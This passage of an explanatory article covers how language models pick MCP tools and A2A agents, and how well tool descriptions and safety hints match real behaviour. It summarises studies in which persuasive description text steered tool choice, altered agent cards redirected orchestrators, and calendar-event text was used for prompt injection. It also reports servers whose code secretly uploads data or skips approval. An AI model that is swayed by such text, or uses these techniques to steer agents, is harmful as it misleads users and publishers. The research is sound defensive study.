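Most registry metadata reaches the host but not the model. The model normally doesn't see the package, the source code repository, the version number, the server's web address, the display title or the behaviour hints, and it can't inspect the code. A host may give the model the server's free-text `instructions`, but unless it provides more than that, the model can't tell whether a publisher has proved that it controls its domain.

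### An experiment that changed one field at a time

Comparing real tools is a poor way to find out which field matters, because two tools that differ in one field usually differ in others too. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, started from the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools in five catalogues. In their sample of email tools, 169 were named `send_email`, and these had 78 different sets of parameters. Only 15% of them used the most common set.

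The researchers then built their own tools for five tasks. They wrote two versions of each server name, tool name and schema, one common in the catalogues and one rarer. For descriptions, they compared a brief one with a fuller one that also explained the parameters. The schemas differed like this:

| Task | Common schema | Rarer schema |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
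| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
| Report an issue on GitHub | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` | One container, `params_dict` |
| Place an order | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` | The same three inside `create_order_requests` |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | `owner` and `repo`, plus the details of the change | One combined `repository`, plus the same details |

In each trial, a model received one request and two, three or five tools. Any of the tools could do the job, and they differed only in one field and a random two-letter tag in the server name. Each task had 50 requests, and the researchers rotated the tools so that each appeared equally often in each position. They ran the trials in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

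### How the formula works

A model might pick a tool because of its schema, or simply because it comes first. To separate the two, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices among several options:

```
P(tool i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / sum over all tools j of exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

`x` is 1 if the tool has the common version of the field (or the fuller description) and 0 if it doesn't. β is how much having that version adds to the tool's total, and γ is how much the tool's place on the list adds, compared with last place. The formula raises e (about 2.718) to each tool's total and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The researchers estimated β separately for each field, task and model.

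If only one of three tools has the common schema and list position has no effect, β = 3.82 gives that tool a weight of e^3.82, or about 45.6, and each of the others a weight of 1. The model then picks the tool with the common schema with probability 45.6 / 47.6, or about 96%. With β = 1.48, its weight is about 4.4 and the probability is about 69%. With β = 0, the probability would be 33%.

A tool's position in the list can greatly change how often the model picks it. If first place is worth γ = 2, second place adds nothing, and the favoured tool comes last, the model still picks the favoured tool about 84% of the time when β = 3.82. When β = 1.48, it picks the favoured tool 34% of the time and an ordinary tool at the top of the list 58% of the time.

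These are the results for three tools, across all tasks and models. An estimate counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Field | Clear estimates | Median size of the clear estimates | Implied share for one favoured tool among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

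The paper gives the medians for schemas and server names, and the other two are calculated from its table of coefficients. All four medians leave out the unclear estimates, so they overstate a field's typical effect. This matters most for tool names, where 23 of the 29 estimates were unclear. The two schema estimates are missing because Gemini and Qwen always picked a tool with the common schema, which leaves the formula without a finite answer.

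### Models read the schema before they choose

In these trials, the input schema, which client code also uses to check requests, affected which tool the model called more than any other field did. For example, all five models preferred a weather tool whose parameter was named `location`, as Harbour Weather's is, to one whose parameter was named `input`.

The models also tended to pick tools with separate fields over tools with a single container. For GitHub issues, they picked a tool with separate fields in 93% to 100% of trials, but they may have avoided the other tool because its `params_dict` accepts anything and doesn't list what should go in it. The order task is a fairer test because both versions list the same three fields. Four of the five models still picked the separate fields more often there, and DeepSeek showed no clear preference.

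The schema a model prefers can depend on how the user phrases the request. The researchers wrote each code-change request twice, once with the owner and repository given separately and once with them joined in a path such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. Every model's preference for separate `owner` and `repo` fields weakened when the request gave a path. GPT's coefficient fell from 3.82 to 1.95, and Qwen's fell from 6.05 to -1.01, which means Qwen preferred the combined field.

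Parameter names can matter a great deal too. The researchers took an email tool with `to`, `subject` and `body`, and changed `to` in a competing copy:

- When they renamed it `recipient_id`, the models picked the renamed tool in only 1% to 10% of trials.
- When they renamed it `receiver`, the models picked it in 35% to 51%, where 50% would mean no preference.

The requests never contained the word "receiver", so a parameter name doesn't need to match the person's wording. A more likely explanation is that `recipient_id` looks like a request for an internal ID number, and the model has only an email address. When the researchers gave the matching fields of both tools the same short descriptions, the penalty for `recipient_id` largely disappeared. For Harbour Weather, a few words beside `location`, such as "City name or postcode", would therefore cost little and might prevent a misreading.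 (Field descriptions were less reliable in the order task, where adding them to the container version helped with some models and hurt with others.)

In another test, one of two email tools had an extra optional `cc` field, for sending a copy to someone else. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked this tool about half the time. When it did, all five models picked the tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. But when the tool with `cc` also had a parameter named `recipient_id`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek picked it in only 53% to 67% of those trials. In the rest, the parameter name led them to choose a tool without `cc`, ignoring the request for a copy.

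### Fuller descriptions help, and tool names hardly matter

All 21 clear estimates for descriptions favoured the fuller version. The advantage seems to depend on what competitors do, though. In the email task, a fuller description helped GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek choose a tool when most of its competitors had brief ones. When most tools had the fuller version, the benefit vanished, and Gemini even began to prefer the brief one. (Whether well-written descriptions also lead to better results is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

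Server names had less effect than schemas, and models sometimes chose the rarer name. Tool names rarely had any clear effect. By contrast, the official MCP Registry's search matches only names. Once Harbour Weather's server is installed, a better name for `get_forecast` is unlikely to bring it many more calls.

In another test, with two email tools that differed in all four fields at once, the schema still had the largest effect in four of the five models. In Qwen, the description had a larger effect than the schema.

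The experiment was limited to five tasks, four of which have no obvious connection to weather. Each trial was a single English request written by GPT-5.6. No tool ran, so the models received no evidence that a tool was slow or wrong, as they might in a long conversation. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and set it to minimal for Gemini.

### Why earlier studies found that descriptions matter more

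*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each model two tools with the same function, the same schema and almost the same name, and edited only one tool's description. The simplest effective edit added that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78% of test cases and the original in 11%. Sentences like this worked on all ten models in the study.

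The researchers also combined several edits without changing what the tool did. They lengthened the description, added a usage example, and claimed that the tool had over 100,000 users, was actively maintained and was trusted by OpenAI. This raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used descriptions of real services. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools, including a group for weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. If a model had no preference, each tool would get 20% of the calls. They scored each model by the fraction of calls that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. For example, if one tool got 60% of the calls and the other four got 10% each, the score would be 0.4. The average scores of the seven models were between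 0.25 and 0.37.

The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but a simple statistical model that combined this with six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling tools' descriptions changed the models' choices more than scrambling their names, and scrambling only their parameters had the least effect.

That last finding doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the text that explains each parameter, and left the parameter names and structure alone. Even with nonsense as the explanation for `location`, a model could still see that the tool takes a location. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure. Faghih and colleagues kept the schemas identical, so their experiment couldn't have detected an effect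 of schemas.

The studies also edited descriptions very differently. Li and colleagues added dry explanations of the parameters, whereas Faghih and colleagues added a sentence urging the model to call the tool. A ratio of 7.5 to 1 between two tools corresponds to a β of about 2, and 12 to 1 to about 2.5. These conversions ignore list order, which probably makes them too low, and the studies used different models and tasks. Still, the results suggest that urging the model to call a tool has more effect than explaining its parameters, and that an awkward schema can reduce calls to a tool by more than either kind of description can increase them.

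There is no fixed ranking of fields. Changing a field has a large effect when it alters whether the tool seems to fit the request, and a small effect otherwise. For example, `receiver` and `recipient_id` were both changes to the same field of the same schema, but only one had much effect.

### Do newer models still fall for praise?

Models newer than GPT-4.1 have similar weaknesses. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini with pairs of tools, one of which had praise in its description, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable fact, such as the forecast's resolution, had about as much effect as a single superlative, so the models evidently did not favor claims that could be verified.

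In a less formal test, all five models favoured sales text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so the least. Wang calls the main results provisional because independent raters hadn't finished checking the wording of the praise.

Praise didn't make nano or mini pick a tool that lacked the necessary region or language. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, nano picked it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, and mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. The worst errors came when the request and the limit used different units, such as a 300 MB file and a limit in GB.

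Harbour Weather's seven-day limit is one such number. If someone asks for a ten-day forecast and a rival offers fourteen days, the model should choose the rival. Based on Wang's results, a small model might still choose Harbour Weather if its description were boastful enough.

Putting the limits in labelled fields, with no sales text beside them, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. The `"maximum": 7` in Harbour Weather's schema is also a labelled limit, so it may help too, though Wang tested listing fields, not JSON Schema.

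In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave 120 tasks to eight models, including larger ones, and planted unsuitable tools among the good ones. On average, unsuitable tools made up 1% of calls per task for Claude Opus 4.8, 18% for GPT-5.2, and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

How often models chose a bad tool depended heavily on its type. One type had an inflated description, such as an "advanced" unit converter with "research-grade" powers. The six larger models chose these in 22% of the tasks that included one. For example, GPT-4.1 used the advanced converter to turn five miles into kilometres. Another type required a parameter that the model had no way to fill in, such as a secret key. The larger models chose that type in fewer than 1% of tasks, while two small open models did so in 25% and 29%.

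This fits what Li and colleagues found about schemas. A capable model can check whether it has the information a required parameter needs, and reject the tool if it doesn't. It can't check a claim of superior quality this way, because nothing else in the tool definition confirms or contradicts the claim.

### The order of the list

When two tools are equally suitable, models often call the one listed first. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions and schemas, and it used the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. In Li and colleagues' order task, all five models picked the first of two tools in 92% to 100% of trials when only the names differed. A difference in schema outweighed list order for some models but not others. GPT picked the tool with separate fields in 97% of trials, whatever its position, while Qwen always picked the first tool.

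Being listed first doesn't always make a tool more likely to be chosen. In Wang's informal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But in the order task, Li and colleagues found that the same model always picked the first tool when the two differed only in a name or description. The experiments used different tasks and listings, and it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. A publisher couldn't plan around such an inconsistent preference, even with some control over the order.

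Reasoning may make a model less sensitive to the order in which tools are listed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of options in multiple-choice questions had almost no effect on models with extended reasoning. But those questions had a right answer, and a choice between two equivalent weather tools doesn't, so more reasoning may not help there. In Wang's tests, the reasoning model o4-mini strongly favoured the first of two neutral listings. The same model also responded most strongly to Faghih and colleagues' assertive sentence, so reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from persuasion either.

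The preference for early options seems to persist in longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that most models still showed it when they had 160 options to choose from, though the options weren't tools.

Which of two equally good tools the model uses matters little to the person asking about the umbrella, but much more to the publishers, especially if they charge per call. If a host keeps its servers in a fixed order, the same publisher could benefit every time. The host could shuffle the list for each request, but it would lose some of the savings from a stable order.

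Blankenstein and colleagues tried another solution, in which a small model removed the tools that couldn't do the job and the software then chose at random from the rest. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average of their scores for tool preference and list order from 0.38 to 0.09. Random choice would suit a marketplace meant to treat publishers equally, but not a host with evidence that one forecast is more accurate or cheaper than another, since it ignores both differences.

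### How a model chooses among remote agents

A2A doesn't prescribe how a client should choose an agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to other agents) fetches the cards of several candidates and puts their free text into a language model's prompt. The model then selects which agent to call, if any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this capability-based routing.

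Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list four of the card's 14 fields as free text for a model: `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider`. For the Event Weather Adviser, the prompt might contain:

```
Event Weather Adviser (Harbour Weather)
Advises on the weather for outdoor events, up to seven days ahead
Skill: Outdoor event advice
  Assesses rain, wind and heat for an event and advises on tents and timing
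  Example: We have a garden wedding in Bristol on Saturday.
           Should we hire a tent?
```

Similar entries for a wedding planner and a travel agent might appear next to it. The exact contents depend on the framework. If it passes on only names and descriptions, the model doesn't receive the wedding example that closely matches the request.

There is much less evidence about which agent card fields affect a model's choice than about which tool fields do. No published experiment appears to change one field of an agent card at a time and measure which agent the model picks. Few public cards exist to study. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. Their tests measured how well software detects manipulated cards, not which agent a model picks. They also cite an experiment in which altered cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's agent.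 That shows that a card's contents can affect the choice, but not which parts of an honest card matter most.

The organisation named in an A2A card's `provider` field might affect a routing model's choice, even though Google's registry search doesn't use that field. Two studies of delegation raise this possibility, though neither used A2A cards. In a pilot study for *ToolOrchestra* (2025), GPT-5 could pass 300 difficult exam questions to any of four models and was told to get the best results at the lowest cost. It chose GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the labels that linked subagents to a model family could also change how much an orchestrator relied on them.

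*LDP* (2026), a proposal for a rival protocol, reports that the router made better choices when it had more information about each agent's identity than an A2A card contains. This is weak evidence that A2A cards contain too little information, because it comes from a small first study by the protocol's own designers.

The results for tools may partly apply to agents. A skill has no parameter schema, the field with the largest effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, so a model has to rely more on the prose. Praise and exaggeration would therefore be a bigger concern for agents than for tools, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

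List order could also matter more. If a framework presents every remote agent to the model as a tool with a single text field for the request, all the schemas are the same, and the model can compare only names and descriptions. Under those conditions, Li and colleagues' models often took the first tool on the list. Order is less likely to matter if the agents do clearly different jobs, as a weather adviser and a travel agent do.

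Some developers use fixed rules, rather than a model, to choose which agent gets a request. *Mind the Boundary* (2026) describes a hub that connects Google's Gemini Enterprise to outside agents and routes requests this way, so that the same request always goes to the same agent and errors are easier to trace. If such a hub had a rule that sent questions about outdoor events to the adviser, Harbour Weather could rewrite its skills without gaining or losing requests.

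## Do descriptions and safety hints match what a tool does?

Suppose Harbour Weather switched to a data supplier that forecasts only five days, and nobody updated the seven-day range in the description of `get_forecast`. A model would still pick the tool for a question about next weekend, and the user would get an error or an incomplete answer, even though the company didn't mean to mislead anyone.

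Researchers have looked for honest mistakes like this in two ways. Some check whether descriptions leave out information a model needs, and find defects in almost all of them. Others compare descriptions with the tools' code, and find a contradiction in roughly one tool in ten.

### Most descriptions leave something out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers from GitHub and four catalogues in March 2025, when the protocol was four months old. They extracted each tool's description together with its code and asked GPT-4o mini to list any problems. If a problem resembled an earlier one, the model filed it in the same category, and otherwise it started a new category. The researchers then matched the categories by hand to established standards for software documentation. They ended up with 18 types of defect in four groups, and these were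 among the most common:

| Group | Defect | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| Functionality | Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Functionality | No guidance on when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Accuracy | Behaviour in the code that the description omits | 931 |
| Accuracy | Behaviour in the description that the code lacks | 572 |
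| Completeness | No account of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| Completeness | Missing side effects | 773 |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

Name clashes have the highest count but are probably the least worrying problem, since hosts can add prefixes to the names. Describing a parameter's meaning incorrectly is more serious, because the model may fill in a value that the code interprets differently.

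These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues describe the same counts as servers in some places and as tools in others, so it isn't clear whether the figures are shares of servers or of tools. They also give no error rate for GPT-4o mini's labels.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a smaller and better-known group of 856 tools on 103 servers, including 23 from official organisations such as GitHub and PayPal. A language model scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: purpose, guidance on use, limitations, parameters, length and examples. In 97.1% of the descriptions, at least one component scored below 3, which counted as a defect, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Official servers had the same problems as community ones.

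The 97.1% figure makes the descriptions seem worse than they are, because the standard is demanding. Under it, a description should have at least three or four sentences and include examples of use. Harbour Weather's "Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead" is accurate and gives a purpose and a limit, but it would still lose marks because it is short and lacks guidance and examples.

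Omissions can still lead a model to fetch far more data than it needs. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. Its description tells the model to use either `period` or "start and end", but doesn't properly define start and end as parameters or give a date format. When asked what happened around last March, a model falls back on `period` and downloads several years of prices. In another version of the server, the description lists `start_date` and `end_date` with their format, so the model can request just the weeks it needs.

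### Do better descriptions help?

A tool with a better description gets called more often. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of server by varying one of their four groups at a time without changing the code. For each kind, they sent GPT-4o mini 100 requests, which ranged from just "Read file" to a full file path with the reason for reading it.

| What the description did well or badly | Chosen when done well | Chosen when done badly |
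|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o mini couldn't see the code, so it couldn't tell which descriptions were accurate. The result for accuracy is probably due to the precise explanations of parameters in the accurate descriptions, and equally precise but false explanations might have worked just as well.

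The researchers then had GPT-4o mini choose among real servers that did the same job. They formed ten groups of five servers, rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard, and left the other four unchanged. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

Wang and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 20%, the share each server would get if the model chose at random. They don't report how often the model chose each server before the rewrite. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models often favour one of several equivalent tools, so some of the rewritten servers may have started well above or below 20%.

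Publishers benefit when agents call their tools more often, but users care whether the task gets done. Hasan and colleagues used a model to expand tool descriptions to cover all six components, then ran agents on MCP-Universe, a set of 231 realistic tasks in areas such as finance and managing code. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67.46% more steps and did worse than before in 16.67% of cases.

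In tests that left out some components of the descriptions, removing the examples caused no measurable harm. Shorter descriptions often did as well as the full ones, although no combination of components was best for every model and subject.

Long descriptions also fill up the model's prompt. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 pieces of feedback on MCP and found reports of tools that failed because their descriptions were too long. Some users had prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions. In advice published by the AAIF, Sam Partee of the software company Arcade.dev recommends descriptions of no more than 600 words that start with a verb, then briefly explain what the tool does and when to use it.

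For Harbour Weather, a second sentence such as "Use this for questions about rain, temperature or what to wear" would probably be worth adding, but a page of examples probably wouldn't.

### Comparing descriptions with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads a tool's description and its code to find descriptions that are false, not just incomplete. The program starts from the function that runs when a model calls the tool, follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and notes any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network.

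A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code. When asked whether they were consistent, the model missed more than half of the real mismatches in a test sample. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them but raised many false alarms. The program therefore prompts the model with both questions and, if the answers differ, has it weigh the two arguments and decide.

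The researchers ran this on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. About 11% of the tools had no description at all. The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Here are some of the cases that the researchers inspected by hand:

| What the description claims | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Gets local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
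| Submits an order to a trading exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs database queries safely | Runs any command, including ones that change the data |
| Converts a PDF on the user's own computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key |

The weather tool that looks up exchange rates is probably a copying mistake, and its users will soon notice. The PDF converter is worse for users because they get the converted document and have no reason to suspect that a copy has gone elsewhere.

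Overclaiming was the most common type of inconsistency, at 35.4% of the flagged tools, and undeclared side effects made up about a quarter. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools were only 8% of the total but accounted for 60% of the cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server are often written with the same templates and habits, so they have the same faults.

The true rate of inconsistent tools may be somewhat higher than the headline figure. People checked 200 of the tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, respectively. At that 2.5% miss rate, the program may have missed around 380 of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description to compare, though this estimate relies on only five missed cases.

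Could a host or registry run such a check? Existing security scanners don't do the job. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches in that sample, two scanners made for MCP caught 50 and 21. A rebuilt version of MCPDiff, an earlier research method that looks mainly for behaviour a description omits, caught 90. (The comparison flatters the new program, since 192 of the 197 were in the sample because it had flagged them.)

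The method also needs the source code. It could audit Harbour Weather's npm package, but it could audit the hosted server only if the company published the server's code and somebody could show that the server ran it. Reading the code wouldn't reveal whether the forecasts are any good.

Neglect probably explains many of the mismatches. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 registry entries for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of servers had their descriptions rewritten. Some of the other descriptions didn't need rewriting.

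Publishers do much better on the parts that software can check. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and managed to start 195 of them. None of the 2,766 tools those servers offered had a serious schema error.

### Agent cards are harder to test

For A2A, surveys have so far checked only whether agent cards have the right form. API Evangelist (2026) examined live cards in July and found only ten that conformed to the specification. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counted far more, so the two surveys must have used very different samples or tests. API Evangelist blames the lack of feedback more than the providers, because a provider can publish a card and never learn whether it works.

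Some of the ten good cards don't lead to an A2A agent. The card from Pydantic, a software company, gives MCP as its preferred transport and points to an MCP server. So does the card listing 16 skills from Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish. A client that supports only A2A couldn't use either server.

No published study seems to have tested whether A2A agents can do what their skills describe. Such a study would be hard to run because the client can't see the agent's code, and a skill such as "advises on tents and timing" has no precise result to check. Someone would have to send the Event Weather Adviser questions and judge the answers.

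### The four behaviour hints

A host also needs information about what a call might do before allowing it. MCP has had four optional hints for this since March 2025. Each is either true or false, with a default that applies when the publisher leaves it out. The table is based on a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol project.

| Hint | What it declares | Default | What a client might do |
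|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people, sites or systems | True | Treat its output with suspicion if true |

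Suppose Harbour Weather lets customers set up storm alerts and adds a tool for deleting them:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_alert",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

A careful host would ask the customer before letting a model delete an alert. If the connection dropped halfway through, the client could safely resend the request, because deleting the same alert twice does no extra harm. A tool that creates alerts should leave `idempotentHint` false if a second call would create a duplicate.

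A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without hints as one that might delete things, do damage if repeated, and bring in text from strangers. `get_forecast` is marked only as read-only, which makes the destructive hint irrelevant. The host still treats its output as coming from the open world unless Harbour Weather sets the open-world hint to false.

It isn't obvious whether the company should. The forecasts come from its own data, so it could argue that the tool's world is closed. But "outside" can mean outside the company's network or the user's computer, and the Model Context Protocol project concedes that the answer depends on where the server runs. It advises treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

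### What is an untrusted hint worth?

The hints were controversial before they were adopted. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they would use a hint "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all such information from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

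The MCP specification defines all of a tool's safety declarations as hints. Clients should distrust these hints unless they come from a trusted server, and each client can decide how much weight to give them.

A host that follows the cautious defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so `"destructiveHint": true` adds no information. The hints that can change the host's behaviour are mostly reassuring ones, such as `"readOnlyHint": true`, and the host can't safely rely on those when they come from a server it doesn't trust.

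Safety hints are more useful where trust already exists. A company that runs its own servers can set the hints itself and let its host skip prompts for tools marked read-only. For everyone else, the host needs some way to decide which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Someone who installs a weather server may not realise that doing so could also affect whether the host asks before calling a tool.

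### How many tools carry hints, and are they right?

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool list of every remote server in the official registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). The lists they got from 4,838 servers contained 98,291 tools, and 74% of these had at least one safety hint.

But one publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. Among the locally installed servers in Afsar's sample, the share was about 41%. Each of those servers put hints on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). Some of the 72 may have added hints routinely, without considering each tool.

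Publishers declared only 3.1% of the remote tools to be destructive. This could mean that few of the tools are destructive, or that publishers omit the hint from the ones that matter most.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, have evidence for the second explanation. They read the source code of servers in the official registry and classed a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By their estimate, 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive hint nor any confirmation step of their own. Another 20% had the hint and no confirmation step. (The sample was small for this purpose, and the second figure could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.)

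When a tool omits a hint, the default applies, so a missing hint isn't a false one. Labeling a destructive tool as safe is the dangerous mistake. Yao and colleagues found it in 5.4% of the destructive tools their detection program flagged, counting only tools that the server doesn't confirm in some other way. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they included tools the program had missed.

Some of these labels may be defensible. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email arguably adds a message without destroying anything. A publisher who set `destructiveHint` to false on an email tool could be following MCP's definition and still count as wrong in this study. People who checked a sample of the study's labels also thought a few of the "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, were harmless or easy to undo.

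There is no good overall figure for how often hints are right. Trofimov and Novikov recorded what servers declared but never called a tool, and Yao and colleagues concentrated on destructive tools. Nobody appears to have checked a large sample of read-only hints, the kind most likely to cause an approval prompt to be skipped.

### Most hosts ignore the hints

Yao and colleagues also traced how 41 popular open-source hosts handle an ordinary tool call at their default settings. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents.

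| What the host does by default | Number of hosts |
|---|---|
| Runs the call without asking | 32 |
| Asks before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the hints | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is the host that decides from the hints whether to ask the user. It asks unless a tool is declared non-destructive and either read-only or closed to the outside world. Microsoft's code editor VS Code is one of the seven that ask, but it doesn't ask about tools declared read-only. Adding a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either asked anyway or didn't ask at all.

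The researchers confirmed some of this by running the software. They set up a server with a tool for deleting notes, gave the tool a hint but no confirmation step, and asked several hosts to delete a note. The coding agent opencode and four of the software kits deleted it without prompting the user. The coding agents Codex CLI and Crush showed a dialog first.

Commercial products require approval more often. Yao and colleagues checked the documentation of seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. They paired each application with each destructive tool and measured the share of pairs in which nobody has to approve the call. Adding the seven to the 25 open-source applications cut that share from 60.7% to 47.5%. This is about the drop expected if all seven ask by default, but it doesn't show whether they use the hints.

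The software kits don't ask for approval because their makers expect the developer who builds an application to add that step, and 12 of the 16 kits offer some way to do it. Some server developers leave approval to the host. MCP lets a server ask the user for confirmation through the host, but one server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". If someone connects such a server to a host that doesn't ask, a model can delete data without anyone's approval.

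Hosts could fix most of this by following the cautious defaults. They would then ask for approval before each call unless the tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host did this, the share of unapproved combinations would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% for the open-source applications, even though so few publishers set the destructive hint.

The drawback is that users would see many unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the detection program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many prompts may start to approve them without reading them. Accurate read-only hints would reduce the number of prompts, so the one Harbour Weather sets on `get_forecast` could help its customers a little, but it would make no difference in most of today's open-source hosts.

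Hosts could also let people filter tools by their hints or show the hints in approval dialogs, but as of March 2026 no client did either, according to the Model Context Protocol project. The closest thing in wide use was a read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

### Would more hints help?

The best argument for richer hints is that the four existing ones describe each tool alone, while much of the danger comes from combining tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The model followed instructions that the attacker had hidden in the description of a calendar event.

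None of the four hints covers whether a tool reads private data. If one did, a host could detect when a conversation had all three ingredients and ask for approval before the next message went out. GitHub and OpenAI encountered this gap in their own products and co-wrote one of the proposals below. The list combines the blog post with the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* from April 2026.

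| Proposal | Subject | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of hints for company policies and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a tool call | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

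The charter set up an interest group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, to consider the proposals together. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. It is also discussing whether a server should be able to label the result of a call, or change a hint from one call to the next. Changing the hint would suit a tool that can both list and delete alerts, because a fixed hint has to cover the worst thing the tool might do. In September, Trofimov and Novikov still counted only the original four hints.

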